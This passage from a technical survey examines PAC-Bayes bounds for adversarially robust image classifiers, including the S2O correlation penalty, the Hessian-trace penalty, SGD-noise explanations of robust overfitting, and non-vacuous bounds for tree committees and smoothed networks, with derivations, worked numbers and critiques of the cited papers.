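Correlation also affects how much the noise can disturb the network's output. As in the layer-norm bounds, the noise must leave the scores nearly unchanged on every input, which limits its spectral norm. If $U_l$ is the noise on layer $l$ written as a matrix, this norm depends on $R_l^c=\mathbb{E}[U_l^\top U_l]/\sigma^2$ and $R_l^r=\mathbb{E}[U_lU_l^\top]/\sigma^2$, which record the correlations between columns and between rows. The extended version of March 2026, *S2O*, arrives at

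$$L_{\text{rob}}(w)\le\hat L_{\text{rob},\mu}(w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\,\Phi(w)\,S^2-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln(Dn/\delta)}{\mu^2n}}\right),$$

$$S=\sum_{l=1}^D\Big(\|R_l^c\|_2^{1/2}+\|R_l^r\|_2^{1/2}\Big).$$

The 2022 version has the same correlation terms but builds on Farnia and colleagues' bound, which includes the minimum input gradient $\kappa$. The 2026 version builds on Xiao and colleagues' bound and does not require $\kappa$.

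Correlated noise never gives a lower value than independent noise in Jin and colleagues' bound, though they describe the bound as an improvement and conclude that training should reduce the correlations. With independent noise and $h$ units per layer, $R_l^c$ and $R_l^r$ both equal $h$ times the identity matrix, and the result is Xiao and colleagues' bound without its logarithmic factor. With correlated noise, the $h$ eigenvalues of $R_l^c$ still sum to $h^2$, so the largest is at least $h$. The determinant of $R_l$ is at most 1. Suppose each layer has 512 by 512 weights and all correlations within a layer are 0.1. Each layer then adds about 13,800 to the KL divergence. The spectral norms of $R_l^c$ and $R_l^r$ rise 52-fold, so $\sigma^2$ has to fall by the same factor, which makes $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$ 52 times as large.

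However, the analyst chooses the noise, and it doesn't have to be correlated, whatever the trained weights look like. Jin and colleagues remark that the theorem holds for any posterior. For any network, independent noise gives the lowest value this bound can take, so a penalty on correlations during training can't lower that value unless it also changes the layer norms or the margins.

Correlated noise could help if it avoided the directions in which the network is most sensitive. This bound can't reflect this benefit because it depends on the size of the noise and the norms of the layers, but not on the angle between them. The 2026 bounds of Yi and colleagues do account for direction.

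### The S2O penalty

Computing determinants and spectral norms at every training step would be too slow, so Jin and colleagues penalize the squared Frobenius norm of the correlation matrix instead. They call the method second-order statistics optimization, or S2O. *S2O* proves that lowering this norm also improves the determinant and spectral norm when all the correlations in a layer are equal, and tests the relationship on 10,000 random correlation matrices of nine variables.

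The penalty also requires an estimate of the correlations, which comes from the curvature of the loss. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a Gaussian around the trained weights whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, so directions of high curvature get little noise. The Hessian of a layer with 1,000 units has $10^{12}$ entries, too many to store. Jin and colleagues therefore approximate it by combining two much smaller matrices. One holds the average products of the signals entering the layer, and the other holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs.

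S2O then uses only the matrix of incoming signals. It inverts this matrix, rescales the inverse to have ones on the diagonal, and adds the squared Frobenius norm of the result to the training loss, once for unaltered images and once for attacked ones.

After these steps, the penalty contains very little information about curvature. S2O leaves out the matrix that contains the second derivatives of the loss, and the rescaling removes any information about overall size, so a Hessian 100 times as large would give the same penalty. In effect, S2O discourages the units of a layer from carrying overlapping information, which may well be useful but is a different aim from flatness.

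### A separate noise level for each weight

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, object that neither AWP nor S2O actually minimizes the bound behind it. They blame the square root, which makes the best posterior hard to find, and use the linear form that appears in the proof one step earlier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\text{rob}}]\le\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\hat L_{\text{rob}}]+\frac1\beta KL(Q\,\|\,P)+C.$$

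Here $\beta$ is a positive number fixed in advance, and $C$ does not depend on $Q$. For a loss between 0 and 1, $C=\beta/8n+\ln(1/\delta)/\beta$.

The prior is again Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, centred on zero. The posterior is centred on $w$, with independent noise of variance $s_i^2$ on weight $i$. Let $H_{ii}$ be the curvature of the robust training loss along that weight. With the second-order approximation of the loss, the right-hand side without $C$ becomes

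$$\hat L_{\text{rob}}(w)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma^2}+\sum_i\left[\frac{s_i^2H_{ii}}2+\frac1{2\beta}\Big(\frac{s_i^2}{\sigma^2}-1+\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2}\Big)\right].$$

More noise on weight $i$ raises the training loss in proportion to the curvature, while less noise raises the KL divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i^2$ to zero gives the best compromise,

$$s_i^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\beta\sigma^2H_{ii}}.$$

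A weight with no curvature gets the full variance of the prior, and a steep one gets much less. At this value the parts without a logarithm cancel, and what remains for each weight is

$$\frac1{2\beta}\ln\big(1+\beta\sigma^2H_{ii}\big)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}2H_{ii}.$$

The inequality holds because $\ln(1+x)$ is never larger than $x$. Adding it up over all weights turns the right-hand side into $\frac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the familiar formula for expected sharpness. Wang and colleagues therefore propose to minimize

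$$\hat L_{\text{rob}}(w)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Their appendix contains the same derivation. It has a few misprints (one line has an extra $\beta$ in a denominator, and several have the trace of the loss instead of the trace of its Hessian), but the logarithm and the final formula are correct for positive curvatures. If a curvature is below $-1/\beta\sigma^2$, the optimum doesn't exist, because the approximate objective keeps decreasing as the noise on that weight grows.

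### From the logarithm to the trace

To get from the logarithm to the trace, Wang and colleagues treat the scaled curvature $x=\beta\sigma^2H_{ii}$ as small, but their settings imply that it is not. The coefficient of $\|w\|^2$ in their training objective is $1/(2\beta\sigma^2)$, which they set to 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 0.0001 on ImageNet. So $\beta\sigma^2$ is 500 on the CIFAR datasets and 5,000 on ImageNet.

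| Curvature of the weight | $x$, CIFAR | $\ln(1+x)$, CIFAR | $x$, ImageNet | $\ln(1+x)$, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 1.8 | 50 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 500 | 6.2 | 5,000 | 8.5 |

For a weight with curvature 1, the trace is about 80 times as large as the logarithm on CIFAR and almost 600 times as large on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues justify replacing the logarithm with the trace by using a Taylor series whose remainder they give as $O(\sigma^4)$. But the next term of that series is $\beta\sigma^4H_{ii}^2/4$ for each weight, and $\beta$ normally grows with the number of training images. For $x$ above 1, the series doesn't converge. The trace is still an upper limit on the logarithm, so the replacement only makes the bound looser.

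The tighter version of the bound also changes what training should aim for, nearly reversing the reasoning behind AWP. With the CIFAR settings and a trace of 10, the logarithm is 8.5 if one weight has all the curvature, but the logarithms add up to about 1,800 if 1,000 weights have curvature 0.01 each. Halving the curvature of the single steep weight halves the trace but lowers the logarithm only from 8.5 to 7.8. Flattening the steepest directions therefore does little to reduce this version of the bound, because the posterior can put less noise there.

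The constant $C$ is missing from the training objective too. Omitting it doesn't affect optimization, since $C$ doesn't depend on the weights, but it matters for the guarantee. For plain adversarial training of a large vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the best trace penalty had a coefficient $\sigma^2/2$ of 0.00001. Since $\beta\sigma^2=500$, $\beta$ is 25 million. Wang and colleagues trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images plus a million images from a generative model. Even if all of them count as independent examples, $\beta/8n$ is about 3, for a loss that is at most 1. This formula for $C$ doesn't apply to the cross-entropy they use, which is unbounded.

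### The penalty on the top layer

Computing the trace for a whole network is expensive, and random estimates of it were too noisy for training, so Wang and colleagues penalize only the trace for the top layer. That trace has a simple formula. Let $z$ be the vector of signals entering the top layer for an attacked image, and $p_k$ the probability the network gives to class $k$. The second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k(1-p_k)$, and the weight from signal $j$ to class $k$ multiplies $z_j$. The curvature along that weight is therefore $z_j^2\,p_k(1-p_k)$, and the sum over all the top-layer weights is

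$$\|z\|^2\sum_kp_k(1-p_k).$$

If the signal has size 1 and the class probability is 0.1, the curvature is 0.09. In the CIFAR settings, this makes $x$ equal to 45, about 12 times its logarithm. The approximation is poor even for ordinary weights in the only layer that the method penalizes.

The formula contains no label. With ten classes, the sum over $k$ is 0.9 when all classes are equally likely and close to zero when the network is nearly certain, even if its answer is wrong. The penalty therefore favours confident predictions and short signal vectors, and the ordinary training loss is needed to keep the predictions correct.

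A low trace in the top layer doesn't imply a low trace overall. In the two-weight network $a\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(b\,x)$, the top-layer trace is $b^2$. Rescaling from $a=b=1$ to $a=10,\ b=0.1$ cuts it from 1 to 0.01 but raises the total trace from 2 to 100.01, and only the penalty on $\|w\|^2$ discourages this rescaling.

Wang and colleagues argue that the top-layer penalty also restrains the layers below. For ReLU networks, they prove a relation between the curvature of each layer and that of the layer above it. The relation includes the squared norm of the weights between the two layers, so it restrains the lower layers only weakly when those weights are large. They tested this on a three-layer network with 100 units in each hidden layer, using 500 points in the plane. After about 60 epochs, penalizing only the top layer reduced the full trace nearly as much as penalizing all the layers. Their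 main experiments use vision transformers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Accuracy under attack

Wang and colleagues started from pretrained transformers and compared several methods on test images under AutoAttack. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by ViT-L16 (24 layers) and the smaller ViT-B16 (12 layers). The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

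| Method | CIFAR-10, ViT-L16 | CIFAR-100, ViT-L16 | ImageNet, ViT-B16 | ImageNet, ViT-L16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 60.8 | 31.7 | 39.0 | 44.1 |
| with averaged weights | 61.7 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| with S2O | 60.2 | 31.7 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| with AWP | 62.4 | 32.6 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| with the trace penalty | 61.7 | 32.8 | 42.2 | 48.8 |

On the CIFAR datasets the methods perform almost equally. The standard error is about half a point, and Wang and colleagues treat differences below one point as insignificant. On ImageNet the trace penalty raised accuracy under attack by 4.7 points with the larger network and 3.2 with the smaller one, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. The gain was 5.5 points with a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer. Combining the penalty with TRADES on the larger network raised accuracy under attack from 40.9 to 48.9 per cent but lowered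 accuracy on unaltered images from 77.8 to 70.1 per cent.

In a speed test on CIFAR-10, the penalty used no extra memory and slowed training by about 5 per cent, while AWP slowed it by a third.

The comparison somewhat favours the trace penalty. Wang and colleagues tried seven strengths and three schedules for it and five sizes for AWP, but they took the strength of S2O from its published code without tuning. They report the best result for each method and mention no separate validation images. On CIFAR, the networks with the trace penalty also had a penalty on $\|w\|^2$ that the others lacked. These differences could easily determine which method does best on CIFAR, where the results are close. They are less likely to explain the gap of nearly five points on ImageNet, where the standard error is about 0.2 and all the methods used the same penalty on $\|w\|^2$.

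The best AWP size on ImageNet was 0.0001, the smallest of the five tested and a fiftieth of the value in Wu and colleagues' main experiments. It gave no clear gain with the larger network. An even smaller size might have done slightly better, but larger ones evidently did not help these pretrained transformers.

Jin and colleagues report better results for S2O than this table shows. In their experiments, adding S2O improved plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART and AWP. *S2O* extends the tests to two more vision transformers and more image datasets. In Wang and colleagues' runs with plain adversarial training, S2O made no difference on CIFAR-100 and slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it gained 2.1 points on ImageNet with the larger network.

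All of these figures are test accuracies. Wang and colleagues report neither robust accuracy on the training images nor the value of their bound for any network. The gain of 4.7 points on test images could mean that the robust generalization gap shrank, or that the network fitted the attacked training images better and the gap stayed the same. The second is a real possibility because the penalty rewards confident predictions. The ImageNet result is good evidence that the trace penalty is useful for training, but it doesn't show whether the penalty works by tightening the bound.

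### Weight norm and curvature in one number

The bound with the trace still leaves the prior variance $\sigma^2$ to choose. A larger value shrinks the part with $\|w\|^2$ and raises the part with the trace. If each layer has its own variance, the best choice makes these two parts equal in every layer, and together they come to

$$\frac1{\sqrt\beta}\sum_l\|w_l\|\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H_l)},$$

where $H_l$ is the block of the Hessian for layer $l$. The variances now depend on the trained weights, so a valid proof needs a grid, as in the SAM theorem. Rescaling whole ReLU layers doesn't change the sum, because the root of each layer's trace falls by the same factor as its norm rises.

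Xu and Zhang (2024) combined the Frobenius norms of the layers with the Hessian trace in a measure they called the Weight-Curvature Index. Whether this index tracks the robust gap is an empirical question.

The formula gives a much tighter bound than the one behind AWP, but it is still vacuous. The toy network has 11.17 million weights, a weight norm of 10 and a Hessian trace of about 560,000. With one variance for all the weights, 50,000 images and the best $\beta$, the bound exceeds the training loss by about 9.8, although the loss is at most 1. With AWP-sized noise, the excess was 8,500. The noise that gives 9.8 is slightly longer than the weight vector, which is far too long for the second-order approximation to be reliable.

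### The noise of training as the posterior

Xu and Zhang have since revised their paper and retitled it *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* In the new version, they drop the index and try to explain robust overfitting. Their posterior is the distribution of weights that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces at a given step, where the randomness comes from the batches. This ties the bound to training more closely than a posterior built from any artificial noise would.

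The calculation is simple for a single weight $w$ with loss $\frac12\lambda w^2$, so that $\lambda$ is the curvature. Each batch gives the gradient $\lambda w$ plus random noise of variance $c$. With learning rate $\eta$, the weight changes from one step to the next as

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the noise. The variance $V$ of the weight therefore follows

$$V_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)^2V_t+\eta^2c.$$

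If training goes on long enough with the same settings, the variance stops changing. Setting $V_{t+1}=V_t$ gives

$$V=\frac{\eta c}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}.$$

The weight fluctuates more if the learning rate or the gradient noise is larger, and less if the loss is steeper. If $\lambda$ reaches $2/\eta$, the fluctuations grow without limit, so a high learning rate keeps SGD out of steep regions. Xu and Zhang use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With a momentum of $q$, they derive

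$$V=\frac{\eta c}{(1-q)\,\lambda\left(2-\frac{\eta\lambda}{1+q}\right)},$$

and the limit on the curvature becomes $2(1+q)/\eta$. At their momentum of 0.9, the limit is 38 for a learning rate of 0.1, 380 for 0.01 and 3,800 for 0.001.

For a whole network, Xu and Zhang apply this formula along each eigenvector of the Hessian. In the bound, the fluctuations raise the average training loss by $\frac12\sum_i\lambda_iV_i$, which Xu and Zhang call the curvature-weighted variance, but lower the KL divergence, which contains $-\frac12\sum_i\ln V_i$.

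Just after the learning rate drops, the variance is larger than its new final value, and the recursion gives the rate at which it shrinks. With $\lambda=2$, $c=1$ and no momentum, the curvature-weighted variance $\frac12\lambda V$ is 0.028 at a learning rate of 0.1. After a drop to 0.01, it settles at 0.0025. The excess over that value halves about every 17 steps, so it almost disappears well within one epoch of 391 steps. For a curvature of 0.001, the excess takes about 35,000 steps, or 89 epochs, to halve. Momentum shortens these times, but the variance in a very flat direction can still be far from its final value when the learning rate drops again.

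### Robust overfitting after the learning-rate drop

In Xu and Zhang's account, the high learning rate early in training confines SGD to regions of low curvature, where it can't lower the robust training loss much further. When the learning rate drops, the curvature-weighted variance drops with it and test robustness jumps. The lower rate also allows higher curvature. As training continues to reduce the robust loss, the curvature and the gradient noise grow, the curvature-weighted variance rises again, and test robustness declines.

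They tracked these quantities for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. For each epoch, they estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the gradient noise along the corresponding eigenvectors. In adversarial training, the top eigenvalues grew fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, and the noise doubled. The estimated curvature-weighted variance and the test error both fell sharply at each cut and then climbed. In ordinary training, the eigenvalues and the noise fell almost to zero after the second cut.

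Both grew much less with AWP, and Xu and Zhang take this as the reason it improves robust generalization. They also suspect that AWP flattens the loss too much, because its robust training loss stayed high. They suggest a more selective version that would not flatten the steep directions the network needs to fit attacked images.

The pattern recurred on other data. CIFAR-100 had higher curvature, more gradient noise and worse robust overfitting than CIFAR-10, and a dataset of house numbers had less of all three. A larger attack distance $\epsilon$ was also associated with higher curvature and worse robustness on test images. These measurements are useful, and they track how robust overfitting develops during training, which a bound for a single trained network can't do. The explanation has several problems, though.

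The curvature-weighted variance depends little on curvature when $\eta\lambda$ is small. Multiplying $V$ by $\lambda$ cancels the $\lambda$ in the denominator, which leaves only the learning rate and the gradient noise. If the curvature in the one-weight example grows from 2 to 8 and the noise variance from 1 to 2, the same proportions as in Xu and Zhang's measurements, the curvature-weighted variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.0052. With the noise unchanged, it would rise by only 3 per cent. Curvature has a large effect only as it approaches the stability limit. It doubles the term at half the limit and makes it ten times as large at 90 per cent. Unless the eigenvalues in Xu and Zhang's measurements were that close to the limit, most of the rise in curvature-weighted variance came from the gradient noise.

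A more basic problem is that the curvature-weighted variance is part of the training loss. In the bound, the loss at the centre of the posterior and the effect of the fluctuations add up to the average training loss over the posterior. Here the posterior consists of the networks that SGD produces, so this average is the robust training loss in the training curves. That loss keeps falling while the network overfits, so a rise in one component of it can't explain why the test loss rises. In the bound, only the KL divergence and a constant separate the training loss from the test loss, and Xu and Zhang found that the logarithmic part of the divergence stayed roughly constant within each stage of training.

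Xu and Zhang also experimented with batch size. Larger batches have less gradient noise and so a smaller curvature-weighted variance, which should reduce overfitting, but Xu and Zhang observed more of it. They explain this by the KL divergence, which grows as the posterior narrows. They therefore attribute overfitting to a rising variance in the main experiment and to too small a variance when the batches are large.

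The KL divergence is also far larger than Xu and Zhang's plots suggest, because they sum over only 20 of about 11 million directions. They argue that the top directions show the trend correctly as long as the other variances hardly change from one epoch to the next. But in their formula, every variance is roughly proportional to the learning rate. With their choice of $\beta=\sqrt{50{,}000}$, a tenfold fall in variance adds 0.1 to the bound if it happens in 20 directions, and about 57,500 if it happens in all 11.17 million. Taken at face value, the full bound implies that robust generalization gets much worse when the learning rate drops, but test robustness jumps. Xu and Zhang do say that their 20-direction sums are not calibrated estimates of the full bound.

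They also offer a proof that a low robust loss requires high curvature. They replace the attack with a linear approximation, which turns the robust loss into the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times the size of the input gradient, and then look for extra positive curvature in the second part. For attacks that limit the change to each colour value, as in the experiments, the term meant to supply this extra curvature is zero unless some component of the input gradient is exactly zero. For attacks of limited Euclidean length, the proof drops a correction as negligible. But it also assumes that, near a well-fitted solution, a change in the weights mainly alters the length of the input gradient rather than its direction, and in that case the correction cancels the extra term. The proof therefore doesn't explain the high curvature reliably observed in adversarially trained networks.

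The calculation assumes a quadratic loss with a fixed Hessian, at least over short periods. This is reasonable for a few hundred steps at a low learning rate. The approximation is weakest near the stability limit, where fluctuations are large and higher-order terms matter, which is also the only place where curvature affects the result much. The formula for $V$ requires positive curvature, so Xu and Zhang leave out leading directions with negative curvature. It also requires the gradient noise to align with the eigenvectors of the Hessian. They checked this for the top 20 directions and found good agreement for adversarial training and AWP, but weaker agreement late in ordinary training. They compute the Hessian with the attacked images held fixed, although a real attacker would adapt to every change in the weights. Holding the images fixed can only understate the curvature of the robust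 loss.

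## Robust bounds below 100 per cent and what they give up

Most of the bounds so far use a prior centred on zero and a posterior made by adding noise to the trained weights. Researchers who have brought PAC-Bayes bounds below 100 per cent changed at least one of these choices. Those who did so for adversarial robustness also changed the classifier, the attack, or both.

### Better posteriors and better priors

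One way to shrink the bound is to train the posterior to minimize it. Gradient descent adjusts the mean and noise level of every weight to reduce the bound itself instead of the training loss alone. Training can then trade a slightly higher error for a much smaller KL divergence. Dziugaite and Roy took this approach in 2017. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) credits them and later groups with informative bounds for relatively small image classifiers, and another group with such bounds for language models. None of that work involved an attacker.

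Another way is to learn the prior, which may depend on any data except those used to compute the bound. *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes the usual recipe, which is to learn a prior from part of the training set, train the posterior on all of it, and compute the bound on the examples not used to learn the prior.

A small calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose the trained weight vector has length 10, and the prior and the posterior both have standard deviation $\sigma=0.01$ on each weight. With a prior centred on zero, the KL divergence is

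$$\frac{10^2}{2\times0.01^2}=500{,}000,$$

and with 50,000 images the textbook complexity term is 2.24. Now use 35,000 of the images to find a prior centre $w_0$, and suppose that further training moves the weights only 0.5 away from it. The divergence becomes

$$\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{0.5^2}{2\times0.01^2}=1{,}250.$$

Only 15,000 images are left for the bound, but the complexity term still falls to 0.21. A flatter loss would also reduce this term, because the network could tolerate more noise. Doubling $\sigma$ would halve the term, whereas moving the prior cut it to less than a tenth of its previous value.

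If the weights do not move from $w_0$, the divergence is zero and the term is 0.02. The bound is then an ordinary test on held-out images, with noise added to the weights. A learned prior can therefore make the bound small for any network that does well on held-out data, regardless of why it does well.

Compressing the network is a third way to keep the KL divergence small. If a code fixed in advance can describe the trained network in $b$ bits, a prior that favours short descriptions gives a KL divergence of at most $b\ln2$. For a complexity term of 0.5 with 50,000 images, $b$ can be about 36,000. The ResNet-18 from the earlier calculations takes up 360 million bits, so one would have to compress it about ten-thousandfold without losing much accuracy. The two robust results below use learned priors and optimized posteriors instead.

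### Majority votes and sampled perturbations

*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) replaces the network with a committee of decision trees. Each tree takes an image and returns a number between −1 and +1, and the committee outputs the sign of the weighted average. The posterior $Q$ is the set of voting weights. The committee is a fixed classifier, so the result is not limited to a randomized predictor.

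They also replaced the worst-case attack with a random perturbation, drawn for each image from a distribution that may depend on the image and its label. The averaged risk is the probability that the committee misclassifies the perturbed image. A stricter version draws $k$ perturbations and counts an error if any of them causes a misclassification. Both risks are at most the true robust error.

The three measures can differ widely. Suppose that 1 per cent of the perturbations drawn for an image would fool the committee. That image adds 0.01 to the averaged risk, $1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$ to the stricter risk with $k=100$, and 1 to the robust error.

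Viallard and colleagues prove that the robust error exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the distribution of sampled perturbed images and the distribution of worst-case ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Computing it requires knowing the worst perturbations, which sampling was meant to avoid.

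The main theorem concerns $r$, the average error of a single tree drawn from $Q$ on a new perturbed image. If $\hat r$ is the same average on $n$ training images, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat r\,\|\,r)\le\frac{KL(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The number of perturbations per image does not appear in the bound, because perturbations of the same image are not independent evidence. Viallard and colleagues double the bound for one tree to get a bound for the committee. If every tree votes +1 or −1, the committee can be wrong only when trees with at least half the voting weight are wrong, so its error is at most $2r$.

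This form is much tighter than a square-root bound when errors are rare. Viallard and colleagues compute the bound on 5,000 images and use the same images to choose among 20 candidate priors, which adds $\ln20$ to the numerator. If the trees make no errors and the KL divergence is zero, the theorem limits $r$ to 0.3 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent from the square-root version. Their theorem for the stricter risk uses a square root. On unaltered images of the digits 1 and 7, an undefended committee had a test error of 0.5 per cent, and the two theorems gave bounds of 1.7 and 9.9 per cent.

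The experiments cover six two-class tasks, three with handwritten digits and three with clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. Viallard and colleagues used about 7,000 images to learn the trees and the prior, 5,000 to learn the posterior and compute the bound, and 2,000 to test. The perturbation distribution, like the prior, must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the team ran PGD against the prior committee, not the final one, and added small uniform noise to the result to get 100 perturbations.

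The table gives percentages for committees trained against this attack, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1 before noise is added. The last column gives the final committee's error under a direct PGD attack.

| Task | Error, one sample | Bound | Error, any of 100 samples | Bound | Error, direct PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 11.1 | 36.0 | 12.9 | 41.4 | 14.8 |
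| Digits 5 and 6 | 4.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 | 21.8 | 5.7 |
| Sandal and ankle boot | 8.6 | 22.7 | 9.6 | 28.3 | 10.3 |
| Top and pullover | 7.7 | 20.3 | 8.1 | 26.9 | 10.8 |
| Coat and shirt | 30.6 | 76.8 | 31.9 | 81.0 | 38.9 |

(The printed bounds seem to include the doubling, since a few elsewhere in the results exceed 100 per cent, which the undoubled bound cannot do.)

For one sample, the bound is roughly three times the error, and much of the excess comes from the doubling. The bound is still informative on most tasks. For coats and shirts it is 76.8 per cent, which is below 100 per cent but uninformative, because with two equally common classes a classifier that ignores the image is wrong only half the time under any attack.

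Viallard and colleagues conclude that their bounds give guarantees for the usual robust risk, noting that the direct PGD error also stays below them. The theorem holds, but it doesn't support this conclusion, because it covers perturbations aimed at another committee, and an attacker who knows the final one can do better. In one of the counterexamples in the paper's appendix, an undefended committee on the digits 4 and 9 had a sampled error of 15.7 per cent and a bound of 38.7 per cent, with perturbations from an iterated gradient attack called IFGSM. When IFGSM attacked that committee directly, the error was 44.7 per cent.

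These bounds do not depend on flatness in weight space. The trees are fixed when the bound is computed, and the KL divergence measures only how far the voting weights are from the prior. With a uniform prior over 1,000 trees, it is at most $\ln 1000$, about 6.9.

### Randomized networks with smoothed inputs

Two years later, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023) gave a bound for neural networks that covers every perturbation within a given distance. The full version is *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024). The predictor is randomized, with its weights drawn from a Gaussian posterior that has a mean and a variance for each weight.

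PGD can underestimate the maximum inside the robust loss, so Mustafa and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class the network predicts most often. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that this works for any classifier, because the guarantee depends only on how often the classifier predicts each class under the noise.

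Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_x$ on each input value and the winning class has probability at least $p_A>\frac12$. Then the smoothed answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

$$\sigma_x\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With their setting of $\sigma_x=0.5$, a class that wins 90 per cent of the time is safe up to a distance of 0.64.

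Mustafa and colleagues count an error whenever the smoothed network's answer is wrong or its safe distance is less than the attack distance $R$. This count can overestimate the robust errors but, apart from a small sampling error, never underestimates them, so it can be used on the right-hand side of a bound. The standard PAC-Bayes theorem, again in its kl form, then bounds the true robust error of the randomized, smoothed network.

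They also use a linear classifier to explain why smoothing is needed. An attack of length $\epsilon$ lowers the classifier's score by $\epsilon\|w\|$, and the weight noise that PAC-Bayes requires makes $\|w\|$ larger on average, so the classifier becomes easier to attack. For example, if $\|w\|=1$ and each of 3,072 weights receives noise of standard deviation 0.02, the typical norm rises to about 1.5, and the attack lowers the score by about 50 per cent more. Smoothing limits this damage because its guarantee doesn't depend on the norm of the weights.

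The certificate requires a lot of computation because Mustafa and colleagues draw 300 sets of weights and, for each one, pass 10,000 noisy copies of every image through the network. Training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. The theorem in the main text also mistakenly divides the allowance for using only 300 sets of weights by the number of images, while the restatement in the appendix correctly divides it by 300. If the certified training error were 40 per cent, the correct version would raise it to 49 per cent before the KL divergence is taken into account, and the incorrect version would raise it to 41 per cent. The difference could shift the bounds noticeably, but it would not by itself make them vacuous.

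They report bounds below 100 per cent for a network of 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one of 41 million weights on CIFAR-10. They plot the bounds as curves that rise with $R$ and describe them as barely above the certified error on test images. Adversarial training improved the certificates without widening the gap much, which surprised them.

That small gap is not directly comparable with the 41-point gap in Wu and colleagues' network. For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues trained the prior mean on 70 per cent of the training images and used the other 30 per cent to train the posterior and compute the bound. Their "training" error therefore comes from images not used to train the prior, and a penalty on the KL divergence kept the posterior from moving far from the prior to fit them.

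In their other experiments, the CIFAR-10 posterior did no better than guessing without a learned prior. Removing the KL penalty improved the training error but made the bounds vacuous.

The bound also covers a weaker attack than the usual one. With $\sigma_x=0.5$ and 10,000 noisy copies, even an image whose copies are all classified the same way gets a safe distance of only about 1.6. The attack in the AWP experiments may change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, which can move the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so the bound can't cover it.

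### Later work on smoothed and linear models

Several groups have since extended this theory. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) combines the two approaches above by taking a majority vote over noisy weights and noisy inputs. The vote is a fixed classifier, and the bound holds for every perturbation within a certified radius. But the complexity term again contains the product of the layers' spectral norms, which made Xiao and colleagues' bounds so large. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) bounds the error of smoothed classifiers on their worst class.

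For linear models, the inner maximum has an exact formula, so it needs neither sampling nor smoothing. The worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ increases the size of the prediction error by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|$. If the error is 1, $\|w\|=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the worst error is 1.2. In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) put this formula into the loss and derive PAC-Bayes certificates for the resulting posterior. The certificates bound a negative log-likelihood, which has no upper limit, so the 100 per cent threshold doesn't apply to them.

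### Whether these bounds cover a network trained with AWP

| Work | Predictor | Attack | Dataset | Bound | Measured test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viallard and colleagues, averaged risk | Fixed vote of decision trees | One sampled perturbation | Six two-class tasks | 6.5–76.8% | 2.1–30.6% |
| Viallard and colleagues, stricter risk | Fixed vote of decision trees | Any of 100 sampled perturbations | Six two-class tasks | 13.7–81.0% | 2.5–31.9% |
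| Mustafa and colleagues | Randomized, smoothed network, 4.8 million weights | Every perturbation up to length $R$ | MNIST | Below 100%, rising with $R$ | Slightly below the bound |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Randomized, smoothed network, 41 million weights | Every perturbation up to length $R$ | CIFAR-10 | Below 100%, rising with $R$ | Slightly below the bound |

None of these results covers a standard network trained with AWP, which has fixed weights and processes each image once, without added noise. Smoothing such a network after training would probably not be enough, because Mustafa and colleagues did not get useful certificates when they smoothed networks trained without input noise.

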